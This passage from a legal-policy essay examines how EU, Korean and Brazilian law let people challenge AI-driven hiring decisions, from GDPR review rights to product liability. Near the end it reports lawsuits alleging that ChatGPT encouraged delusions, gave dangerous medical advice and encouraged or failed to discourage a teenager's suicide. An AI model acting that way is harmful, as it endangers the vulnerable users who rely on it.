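Even if only individual rights can fully serve dignity and legitimacy, advance oversight can partly serve them. Malgieri and Pasquale want licence applicants to publish a justification, which would also show whether a product uses legitimate grounds, without any job applicant having to ask. But a software firm writing that justification in advance can't foresee every reason for a career gap, and a job applicant would still have no chance to explain theirs.

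Kaminski's claim about public scrutiny is more unusual, because it implies that individual rights can help people who never exercise them. An impact assessment is supposed to involve the company, the regulator and outsiders such as affected people or civil society groups. Kaminski notes that under the GDPR, companies usually conduct it internally or, at most, with the regulator. Journalists and NGOs can partly make up for this by combining what individuals learn through their own requests into an account of the whole system. Stories about particular people may also persuade the public better than an agency's statistics. Kaminski admits that compiling such accounts takes a lot of time, money and coordination, and leaves open whether the disclosures would be good enough.

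Kaminski also expects the two halves to conflict at times. For example, a company that quickly settles every complaint treats complainants well, but it may also prevent others from noticing a pattern in the complaints.

### What would individual disclosures reveal about a model?

The Uber case fits Kaminski's account well, since complaints from individual drivers led to the fine. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* (2020) describes a submission to the European Commission that lists many other real examples of people using their access rights collectively, and complains that this use was neither recognized nor properly enforced.

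However, the drivers all dealt with one company, which ran the system, whereas people affected by a general-purpose model deal with many unconnected deployers. Suppose the job applicant asks the employer for an explanation and learns that the product scored the CV at 58, that the employer's threshold was 65, and that the career gap lowered the score by ten points. This would help the applicant contest the rejection, but it would not show whether the ten-point reduction came from the model or from the software firm's scoring scale, and the employer may not know either.

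Collecting more disclosures helps little if they concern the same few products. Suppose an NGO gathers disclosures from 200 rejected applicants with career gaps, who between them encountered four screening products. Three of the products run on one model and penalise gaps, while the fourth runs on another model and does not. This may be evidence against the first model, but it could also be chance. If every product had a 50% chance of penalising gaps whatever model it used, this pattern would still occur about 6% of the time (one in 16). Disclosures from another 2,000 applicants would hardly change that, since they would still concern only four products. The NGO would also need to know which model each product used, which companies often do not disclose.

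If the model is publicly available, a researcher could get a better answer in an afternoon, without any individual right, by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the career gap. But there are thousands of possible biases to test, and the disclosures can give the researcher a reason to test for this one.

Kaminski's argument therefore still applies to general-purpose models, but less strongly. Individual cases can supply leads but are a poor substitute for public scrutiny of the provider. That scrutiny has to come mainly from published test results and from researchers and evaluators with access to the model. The argument is stronger when people use a provider's own chatbot, because the provider then has to answer them itself.

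### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is probably the most ambitious attempt at collaborative governance of AI so far. The AI Act let the AI Office invite model providers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing it up, while civil society groups, academics and downstream providers could "support" the process.

Almost 1,000 participants joined the first meeting in September 2024. Independent experts, rather than the companies, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version came out in July 2025, more than two months late. Everyone could send written comments, but the large model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups had to make their case in online meetings with hundreds of other people. Corporate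 Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, criticised this as privileged access.

The treatment of large-scale discrimination changed between drafts in a way that matters a great deal to the applicant. The first draft listed it among the systemic risks that every provider of the most advanced models had to assess. By the third draft it had moved to a longer list of risks that providers only had to consider, and it stayed there.

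The order of events doesn't prove regulatory capture. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities, and the chairs could reasonably conclude that discrimination doesn't qualify because much weaker systems also discriminate. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. The final Code still normally requires outside evaluators, which some large providers had opposed, and Meta refused to sign it. The more convincing complaint is that people likely to be harmed by biased products had much less opportunity to argue against the change than the providers had to argue for it.

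Signing made compliance easier to show and could reduce any fine. In the first year, the Commission would also assume good faith if signatories had not yet implemented everything. Providers that did not sign could expect more requests for information, because they would have to explain their own methods.

Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, worry about rewards of this kind. Their example is the Colorado AI Act as passed in 2024. Under that law, a company could consult a community about a new system and go ahead despite its objections. If the attorney general sued, the company would have a defence because it had followed a recognised risk management framework. Nobody outside the company might ever hear of the objections, in which case future lawmakers would learn nothing from them.

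They see the same danger in the technical standards that will eventually create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Code is less risky in this respect because following it does not conclusively prove compliance. But if a women's organisation warned a provider about career gaps, the warning might appear only in a confidential report to the AI Office, or not at all.

### The Digital Services Act gives users and regulators separate roles

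The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has combined individual rights with systemic oversight for long enough to produce results. When a platform such as Instagram removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user reasons. The user can appeal to the platform, which must not leave the appeal decision entirely to automated systems. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified out-of-court settlement body or sue.

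Platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month must also assess their systemic risks every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The DSA's systemic risks are broader than the AI Act's and include illegal content, threats to elections and harm to fundamental rights, whether or not advanced AI is involved. The DSA also has codes of conduct, such as one on disinformation whose signatories include Google, Meta and TikTok. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes the first reports under that code.

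People use their rights on an enormous scale.

| Type of challenge | Period | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the platforms themselves | First two years | 165 million | Platforms reversed 30% |
| Disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok before settlement bodies | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | Bodies overturned 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, decisions after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | Overturned 59% |
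| Appeals Centre Europe, decisions without the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 7,378 | All for the user by default |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) and the others from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The platforms' own appeals matter most because they reversed almost 50 million decisions. But platforms make billions of such decisions, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

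The results from settlement bodies are less impressive than they look. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, decided about 88% of its cases for the user, but most of those were default rulings made because the platform did not send the disputed content. This problem was worst for account suspensions, where people submitted more than 5,000 eligible cases and the body had been able to review the content in fewer than 150 by the end of March.

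A favourable decision also only obliges the platform to engage in good faith. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin. The content ended up as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, compared with about 13% on Meta's platforms. Complainants got the outcome they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's growth, although the low figures for Meta do not help to promote it.

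New settlement bodies are still opening, including one announced in June in Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026). Tar's *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission has ordered a study of the system. The study covers platforms' data sharing and whether outcomes are enforceable across borders.

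These cases can inform systemic oversight. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed platforms' decisions to leave up posts that people had reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with 70% of them. As with the insurance appeals, that figure covers only the cases that people chose to bring, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech platforms miss, but it does give an auditor a good reason to draw a representative sample. The Centre passed its findings to the Commission and the board of national regulators for their report on systemic risks. The DSA also lists carrying out settlement decisions among the ways a very large platform can reduce its risks.

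### What the platforms' auditors found

Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every audit report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions in the first round in 2024. The second round covered 23 platforms and search engines. Nineteen received negative opinions, Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports with the rest.

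A single failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion is only weak evidence that the auditors were tough. However, DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that most first-round opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks were positive, sometimes with comments. Only X received any negative ones. The auditors gave no opinion on these duties for four providers that the Commission was already investigating.

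The reason seems to be that the auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, whether it had linked each risk to a measure, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law's requirements. A platform could pass with a well-documented measure that did not work. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that some of the benchmarks for compliance came from the platforms. Auditors also varied widely in their methods and technical depth when they examined AI systems. *Beyond Self-Reporting*, an academic study of 19 of the audit reports, found that verifying what platforms disclose was a serious problem.

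Outsiders have trouble filling the gap. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, found that platforms do not name the people they consult about risks or say whether the consultation changed anything. Kaminski considers this kind of public accountability essential. Regulators have been more satisfied. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes a study that found large risks but judged the platforms' management of them generally effective.

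Publication has at least made such disagreements possible. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the latest reports, released in late 2026, legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a public library that lets people search the reports through an AI assistant and trace each answer to a page. The AI Office's model reports are confidential, so nobody could build a similar library for them.

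The DSA now also applies to one major AI service, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks and pay for audits. However, the designation does not give users the DSA's rights to an internal appeal and out-of-court settlement, because those rights apply to online platforms, not search engines. It also covers only ChatGPT itself, not the models that OpenAI sells to other companies, such as our software firm.

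### Does correcting individual cases achieve anything?

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, doubted the value of the DSA's appeals before most of them had happened. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that the most important decisions come before any individual post is judged, when staff design the automated filters or decide how many wrongful removals and missed violations to tolerate. Reviewing individual posts leaves those choices alone and produces what Douek calls "accountability theatre". In Douek's view, lawmakers wrongly imagine a platform as a court that judges one post after another, so giving users more of the rights they would have in court seems the natural reform, but platforms handle too many posts too quickly for that.

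Douek would regulate the earlier decisions through measures such as annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality assurance and audits, enforced by a government agency. Ari Waldman, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell, also highlighted the idea of protecting staff who work on fair moderation from departments with other priorities. Waldman was largely persuaded but warned that companies could carry out this kind of compliance just for show, too.

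*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (Klonick, 2023) makes that objection at greater length. Kate Klonick, whose research on platforms was one of Douek's targets, agrees that moderation is a system and that individual appeals often come too late and offer too little. But Klonick denies that earlier scholars had missed this, and argues that taking the system seriously means keeping individual review, because human reviewers' decisions about posts feed back into the automated filters. Klonick also cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that observing factory workers more closely could make them hide more. Requiring plans, reports and audits might likewise lead platforms to look better without moderating better. Klonick also considers it dangerous to let a government agency enforce a standard as vague as "quality" over what citizens may say.

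The DSA's first years partly support both of them. Douek's description fits Meta's response to User Rights and thousands of default decisions in which nobody looked at the content. But platforms also reversed almost 50 million decisions, and this was not theatre for the people who got their posts or accounts back. As Klonick predicted, the audits were open to the same criticism as the appeals, because auditors could approve a platform's process without showing that it reduced any risk.

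Neither side can yet show whether appeals improve the system. If platforms learned from their mistakes, the share of successful appeals might fall over time, but the Commission's 30% is a single figure for the whole period, so it can't show a change.

Klonick's point about feedback is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. When a platform loses an appeal, it can adjust the filter that made the mistake because it runs that filter. An employer that reverses a rejection does not run the model and may never tell the software firm about the error, and the firm may never tell the provider. Lawmakers would have to create that feedback, for example by requiring deployers to report successful challenges to the software firm and the model provider.

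### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act is in force. Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee in 2025 to examine it. The table describes the Senate's version, which the Chamber can change.

| | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Brazil's Bill 2338 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace period before fines | Passed by the Senate and sent to the Chamber of Deputies |
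| Oversight of model developers | Risk management for models that took at least 10^26 operations to train and meet other criteria | Tests and risk reduction before release for general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What affected people get | A meaningful explanation, as far as technically and reasonably possible | An explanation, a right to contest and human review for high-risk systems |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won, or about $20,000 | 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of revenue in Brazil |

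The South Korean Act classes AI as "high-impact" if it makes important judgements about people, including in recruitment. Companies that develop such AI or build products with it must manage its risks, arrange for human oversight and plan how to explain its results. The software firm in our example would have these duties, but the employer might not. Korean civil society groups have complained that an organisation that only uses a product it has bought counts as a "user" and escapes most of the obligations. This is almost the reverse of the GDPR, whose obligations fall mainly on the employer.

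The Act also treats the explanation as a general principle and sets no deadlines or appeal process for it. South Koreans have firmer rights under their data protection law, which since March 2024 has let them refuse some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation. Those rights apply to the organisation that controls the personal data, usually the employer. South Korea therefore has both provider oversight and individual rights, but in separate laws, and neither law entitles the applicant to a review by the model's provider.

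Brazil's bill would give individuals broader rights. Brazilians can already request a review of an automated decision, but in 2019 the president vetoed a requirement that a person conduct it. The bill would restore human review for high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment. It covers recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter glance at each score. Groups of affected people would have the same rights and could go to court collectively.

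The bill also places duties on "AI agents", a term that covers developers, distributors and deployers. This gives people more scope than Article 22 does to bring a claim against a company further up the supply chain. But the review rights concern the effects of a high-risk system on a person or group, and here that system is the screening product. The model's provider could perhaps help to explain a score, but it could not reopen the employer's decision. It would owe its own duties on systemic risk to the regulator.

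A law can therefore include both provider oversight and individual rights without connecting them. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, an American article on privacy law, notes that most recent privacy proposals already combine individual rights with internal compliance structures, and that lawmakers seem stuck on this model. But a person's challenge to a decision rarely leads anyone to re-examine the system behind it.

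Kaminski and Malgieri propose connecting provider oversight with individual rights through group rights. An affected group could contest an AI system, make the company reassess the system's risks, or even prompt a recall. They want these challenges to be able to change a system's design, whereas a successful Article 22 challenge may change only one decision. If the right extended to model providers, a women's organisation with evidence from several employers could make the provider test how its model treats career gaps and respond to the results, without having to prove why any one applicant was rejected.

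Consulting affected groups is difficult in practice. Someone has to decide who speaks for people with career gaps, most of whom have never met. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest working through existing bodies such as trade unions and consumer associations, while taking care not to hear only from a group's most privileged members. Constant consultation would also exhaust small organisations. Groups also need information to make a good case, but providers tend to share it with technical experts under confidentiality agreements. Kaminski and Malgieri therefore want regulators to give these groups the results of risk assessments directly, without revealing trade secrets.

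## What a harmed person can still do

In the EU, the rejected job applicant can ask for a review, an explanation, an investigation or compensation. Most of these requests go to the employer. The table assumes, as before, that a software firm built the screening product on another company's model and that nobody read the CV before the rejection went out.

| Route | Whom it binds | What it can yield | Where it ends |
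|---|---|---|---|
| Review under GDPR Article 22 | The employer | A person reconsiders the rejection | It covers one decision, and the post may be gone |
| Explanation under AI Act Article 86 | The employer | An account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No reconsideration, and an unclear start date |
| Complaint under AI Act Article 85 | The software firm or the employer | An authority may investigate | No right to a decision |
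| Compensation under the GDPR or discrimination law | Mainly the employer | Money | The applicant needs evidence that the employer holds |
| Product liability | The software firm, perhaps the model's provider | Money for injury, damaged property or lost data | Losing a job opportunity does not count |
| Collective action | Companies that broke certain EU laws | A court order or compensation | Only approved organisations can sue, and applicants may not count as consumers |

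### Review and explanation from the employer

A request for review under Article 22 is the most direct route. The employer normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. It may have filled the post by then, and the GDPR does not oblige it to reopen the hiring process. The request can still be worthwhile, because an explanation that mentions the career gap is evidence for a compensation claim.

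The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that filter job applications (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

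Article 86 probably adds little for our applicant. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR already requires an explanation of fully automated decisions. Article 86 would matter more to someone whose CV a recruiter had properly considered alongside the score. That person cannot use Article 22 but could still ask for an explanation of the AI's role, though they would have no right to have the decision reconsidered.

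It is also unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the July 2026 amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) did not postpone it. But they did postpone the rule that classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk. For hiring tools, that rule now applies from 2 December 2027. An employer can argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before then, so applicants cannot yet demand an explanation. An applicant can reply that Annex III already exists and that lawmakers who rewrote dozens of provisions would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The employer's reading seems to fit the wording slightly better, since Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed in Annex III.

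Another obstacle could remain after December 2027. If a high-risk system was on the market before that date, the Act generally applies to the companies that make or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of the same product are also exempt. Under a literal reading, an employer that keeps using an unchanged screening product from before the deadline might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. In practice, the exemption may not last long, because software changes often and replacing the underlying model with a newer one would arguably be a significant change.

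An employer may pay little even for a clear breach. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the consolidated text, lists the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national rules. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them, but that duty does not apply until December 2027 either. Until then, some applicants will not know that such a system was used.

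### Complaining about the product

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI products, whether or not they were harmed. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures.

The GDPR gives complainants much stronger rights than the AI Act. A data protection authority must report on the progress or outcome of a complaint within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it fails to do so or to challenge its decision. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, also describes the AI Act's rights as limited compared with the GDPR's.

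At present the applicant would also struggle to name a breach, because the Act's requirements for hiring tools on data quality, accuracy and human oversight do not yet apply. A complaint could succeed now if the product did something the Act already prohibits, such as inferring candidates' emotions from a video interview, but penalising career gaps is not one of the prohibited practices. Some countries may not have an authority ready to receive the complaint. Several had yet to appoint one in summer 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

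If the model's developer had also made the screening product, the complaint would go to the AI Office. Since July 2026 the Office has been solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can use its powers in response to an individual's complaint, even before opening an investigation, and it must publish its decisions on breaches. The employer would still answer to the national authority.

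When a national authority refers a case to the AI Office, the Office must reply within four months saying whether it will act. An individual who complains gets a reference number and, if the complaint is outside the Office's remit, a notice saying so.

### Complaining about the model

The European Commission tells people not to use its complaints tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties described earlier for providers of general-purpose models. It has a separate channel for those complaints under Article 89(2), open only to downstream providers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to explain why they qualify.

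So the software firm can complain that the provider withheld information about how the model treats career gaps. The applicant whom the model marked down cannot make that complaint, and neither can the employer if it only uses the finished product.

The firm may not want to complain. PPC Land, a trade news site, points out that complainants must give their names and that the model's provider can see the file when it defends itself. A firm whose only product runs on that model has reason to stay on good terms with the provider. It may also have no reason to object if its customers are satisfied with the scores.

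The applicant could argue that Article 85 covers complaints about model providers, because it lets people complain about an infringement of "the provisions of this Regulation", which include Articles 53 to 55. *Recital 170*, the matching passage in the Act's preamble, is just as broad. But these complaints go to a market surveillance authority, which the Act defines as a national body, and only the Commission can enforce the rules on models. The applicant could ask the national authority to involve the Commission, but neither has to act.

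An organisation might get further by becoming a downstream provider, which would give it a right to complain about the model's provider. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* covers anyone who provides an AI system that integrates a model, whether for payment or free of charge. A women's organisation might qualify if it built a small CV-checking tool on the same model and gave it to its members. The Commission could object that the organisation had built the tool only to gain the right to complain, although the definition does not mention motives.

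The whistleblower tool accepts reports about model providers, including anonymous ones. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is open only to people with a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose model or of a system that the AI Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) gives employees, contractors, shareholders and managers as examples. The applicant has no such connection and so cannot use the tool.

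People who apply for jobs at the model's provider may be an exception. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, also protects people who learn of a breach while applying for a job. An applicant who discovered a breach at the provider this way would therefore be protected against retaliation, and could also argue that they had a professional connection. Someone who applied to an ordinary employer would be protected for reporting that employer, but would not be an eligible whistleblower against the model's provider.

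Data protection law gives people a formal way to pursue a model provider if it decides how to use their personal data. In March 2025, for example, the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children. The complaint was possible because OpenAI ran the chatbot and was responsible for how Holmen's data was used. But when a software firm sends our applicant's CV to a model, the provider is usually processing it on someone else's behalf rather than deciding how to use it.

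The applicant therefore has no formal right to complain that a provider broke the AI Act's rules on models. They can still write to the Commission, which can act on information from any source but does not have to investigate.

### Claiming compensation

The AI Act does not give anyone a right to compensation. According to its preamble, EU and national law already provide effective remedies. The applicant's remedies come mainly from the GDPR and discrimination law.

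Article 82 of the GDPR allows claims for financial loss and for "non-material" damage such as distress. The Court of Justice has held that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that a breach alone is not enough. In a 2025 case where a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person, the Court accepted that negative feelings such as annoyance can count if the claimant proves them. Awards are often small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for losing control of personal data in a leak from Facebook.

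If the employer broke Article 22, our applicant could claim for distress and perhaps for lost wages. To get the wages, they would have to show that they would probably have been hired. A company that processes data for the employer can also be liable under Article 82, but only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the employer's instructions, and bias in a model does not by itself amount to either.

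Discrimination law fits the applicant's complaint better, because a penalty for career gaps may be indirect sex discrimination unless the employer can justify it. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

Getting those facts is difficult. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, applied twice for a job at a German company, met the requirements and never got an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU discrimination law did not entitle her to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But a company's refusal to disclose anything could count as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. The GDPR may now entitle an applicant to more information about an automated rejection than Meister could get about a human one, but only about the applicant's own case.

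Winning a claim may not bring much money. Li notes in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* that a German victim of hiring discrimination may get only three months' wages. That limit applies to applicants who would not have got the job even in a fair process, which is nearly all of them when hundreds apply for one post.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim against manufacturers without proving carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, once national law has implemented it. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

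The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A company that makes a defective component is liable too, and a component can be intangible, so a harmed person could also claim against the provider of a general-purpose model that someone else built into an app. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

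Suppose a health app built on a general-purpose model tells someone to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and they end up in hospital. The injured person would have to prove that the app was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier to prove in two ways.

Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That evidence could include test results that the claimant would otherwise never see.

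The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If a case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

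The company in the example could still argue that the harm came from information rather than a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The injured person would answer that the app generated the advice itself, so the fault lay in how the software worked. This distinction will matter a lot for chatbots because almost everything they produce is information.

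Advance oversight can help an injured person's claim. If an authority has already found that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement, the person has much less to prove. The AI Act's duties on model providers may not count as such requirements, because they are more about assessing and reducing risks than about how a product must perform.

The main limit is on the kinds of damage.

| What happened | Covered by the directive? |
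|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice injures a user | Yes |
| A user develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A faulty AI agent deletes someone's family photos | Yes, if the loss causes a cost, such as recovering them |
| AI agents break into a company's servers | No, because only people can claim |
| A screening product costs an applicant a job | No, because this is purely financial loss |
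| A product discriminates against women | Not by itself |
| A product reveals private information | Not by itself |

The words "by itself" leave a little room for a claim if the rejections caused our applicant a medically recognised depression, which is a type of damage the directive covers. The applicant would still have to show that the screening product was defective, which under the directive means it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Li, writing about the draft directive, thought that a recruitment system trained on discriminatory data would not meet this definition of defective.

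### The liability law that the EU dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for harms of this kind, the AI Liability Directive. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allowed them. As Li explains, courts could have ordered the provider or user of an AI system to disclose evidence, even to someone who had not yet sued. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's output.

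In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The applicant lost a way to get evidence from the software firm as well as from the employer.

It is debatable how much difference the directive would have made. It would not have created any new right to damages, and discrimination law already shifts part of the burden of proof to employers. To get a disclosure order, claimants would first have had to show that their claim was plausible, and Li doubted that many could do so when an opaque system hid the discrimination. But such an order could have produced the evidence our applicant most needs, which is evidence of how the product treats other people with career gaps.

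### Suing as a group

Since 27 July 2026, approved organisations have been able to bring collective actions for consumers under the AI Act. In these actions, a court can order a company to stop what it is doing or to compensate the people affected. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to keep compliance records good enough to defend against such claims.

The whole Act is on the list, including Articles 53 to 55, so a consumer organisation that cannot use the Commission's complaints tool against a model provider might still be able to sue the provider. The provider would probably reply that only the Commission can enforce those articles. The organisation could answer that lawmakers would have excluded them from the list if they had meant to. It would also have to prove that the breach harmed consumers, which is hard when the evidence is in confidential reports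 to the AI Office.

Job applicants have the additional problem that they may not count as consumers under the collective actions law, which defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Applicants are not running a business, but they are not buying anything from the employer either, and applying for a job may count as part of their profession.

This question doesn't arise under the GDPR, because its Article 80 applies to anyone whose personal data a company has processed. A nonprofit organisation can complain or sue for people who have asked it to, and in some countries it can act without being asked. This is probably the safer choice for a group of rejected applicants, but the complaint or lawsuit would be against the companies that controlled their data, usually the employers.

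### What Kaminski thinks risk regulation leaves out

The gaps in these routes result partly from how lawmakers chose to regulate AI. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) examines why legislators in the United States and the EU chose risk regulation, which tries to reduce the chance and severity of harm across a whole system. Kaminski argues that this was a choice with "policy baggage". Legislators could have relied more on bans or lawsuits, for example.

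Risk regulation typically does not compensate injured people. Under the AI Act, for example, fines that the AI Office imposes on providers of AI systems go into the EU's general budget. The Office could fine the maker of a discriminatory hiring product €15 million without any of the money going to applicants.

Kaminski also argues that risk regulation works best on harms that people can count. An auditor can count how many women a product rejects, but has no comparable figure for the indignity of having a machine discard one's application. Even countable harms raise questions of fairness, such as whether a product may advance women at 80% of the rate for men, and Kaminski warns that risk regulation can make such policy decisions look technical.

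Advance oversight also omits the option of not using a technology. Kaminski calls rules that try to fix a system so that people can use it "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. A provider that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to consider whether its model's risks are acceptable, but not whether employers should let software reject people at all.

The AI Act only partly fits this criticism. It bans several uses outright, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has taken adequate precautions to prevent this. Risk regulation can therefore include bans, but the Act bans only a short list of practices, which doesn't include automated hiring.

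The last omission Kaminski identifies in risk regulation is the feedback that lawsuits provide. A claim can reveal an unforeseen harm, force a company to hand over internal documents and make it pay for a problem it had ignored. Regulators can collect incident reports instead, but Kaminski notes that attempts to make risk regulation more responsive are vulnerable to capture by the industry. Feedback from lawsuits is also incomplete, because companies often settle confidentially and harms too small to sue over produce none.

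### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Recent American cases show that a company that built a model can be sued after harm occurs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

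More than a dozen private suits make similar claims, though the number of suits doesn't prove the claims are true. One of the earliest came in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility.

The suits may already have provided some of the feedback Kaminski describes. OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week of the Raine family's claim. The case also attracted a lot of publicity, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the legal threat contributed.

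These claimants have advantages that our applicant lacks. OpenAI built the model, turned it into a chatbot and offered it directly to the public, so it is clear which company to sue. The users' conversations provide a written record. The alleged harms include deaths, which justify an expensive lawsuit and have always fallen under product liability law. A person suing in Europe over an injury of this kind could use the revised directive if the product was new enough.

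A hiring case in California is closer to the applicant's situation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday, alleging that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that it did not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let it proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether it had.

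Mobley's case reached Workday, the equivalent of our software firm. Reaching a company that supplied Workday with a general-purpose model would be much harder, because employers do not delegate any of their hiring to that company. The claim also depended on American discrimination law, under which an employer's agent can itself be liable.

Attorneys general can afford to sue a large provider and can demand changes that benefit everyone, but they choose which harms to pursue and when to settle. A person whose experience appears in a state's complaint does not control the case and may receive nothing from it.

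### Are legislators replacing review rights?

Lawmakers do not appear to be replacing individual review with oversight of providers. The United Kingdom, the EU and Colorado have all recently changed their rules on review rights or proposed to, but none of them gave better supervision of model providers as the reason.

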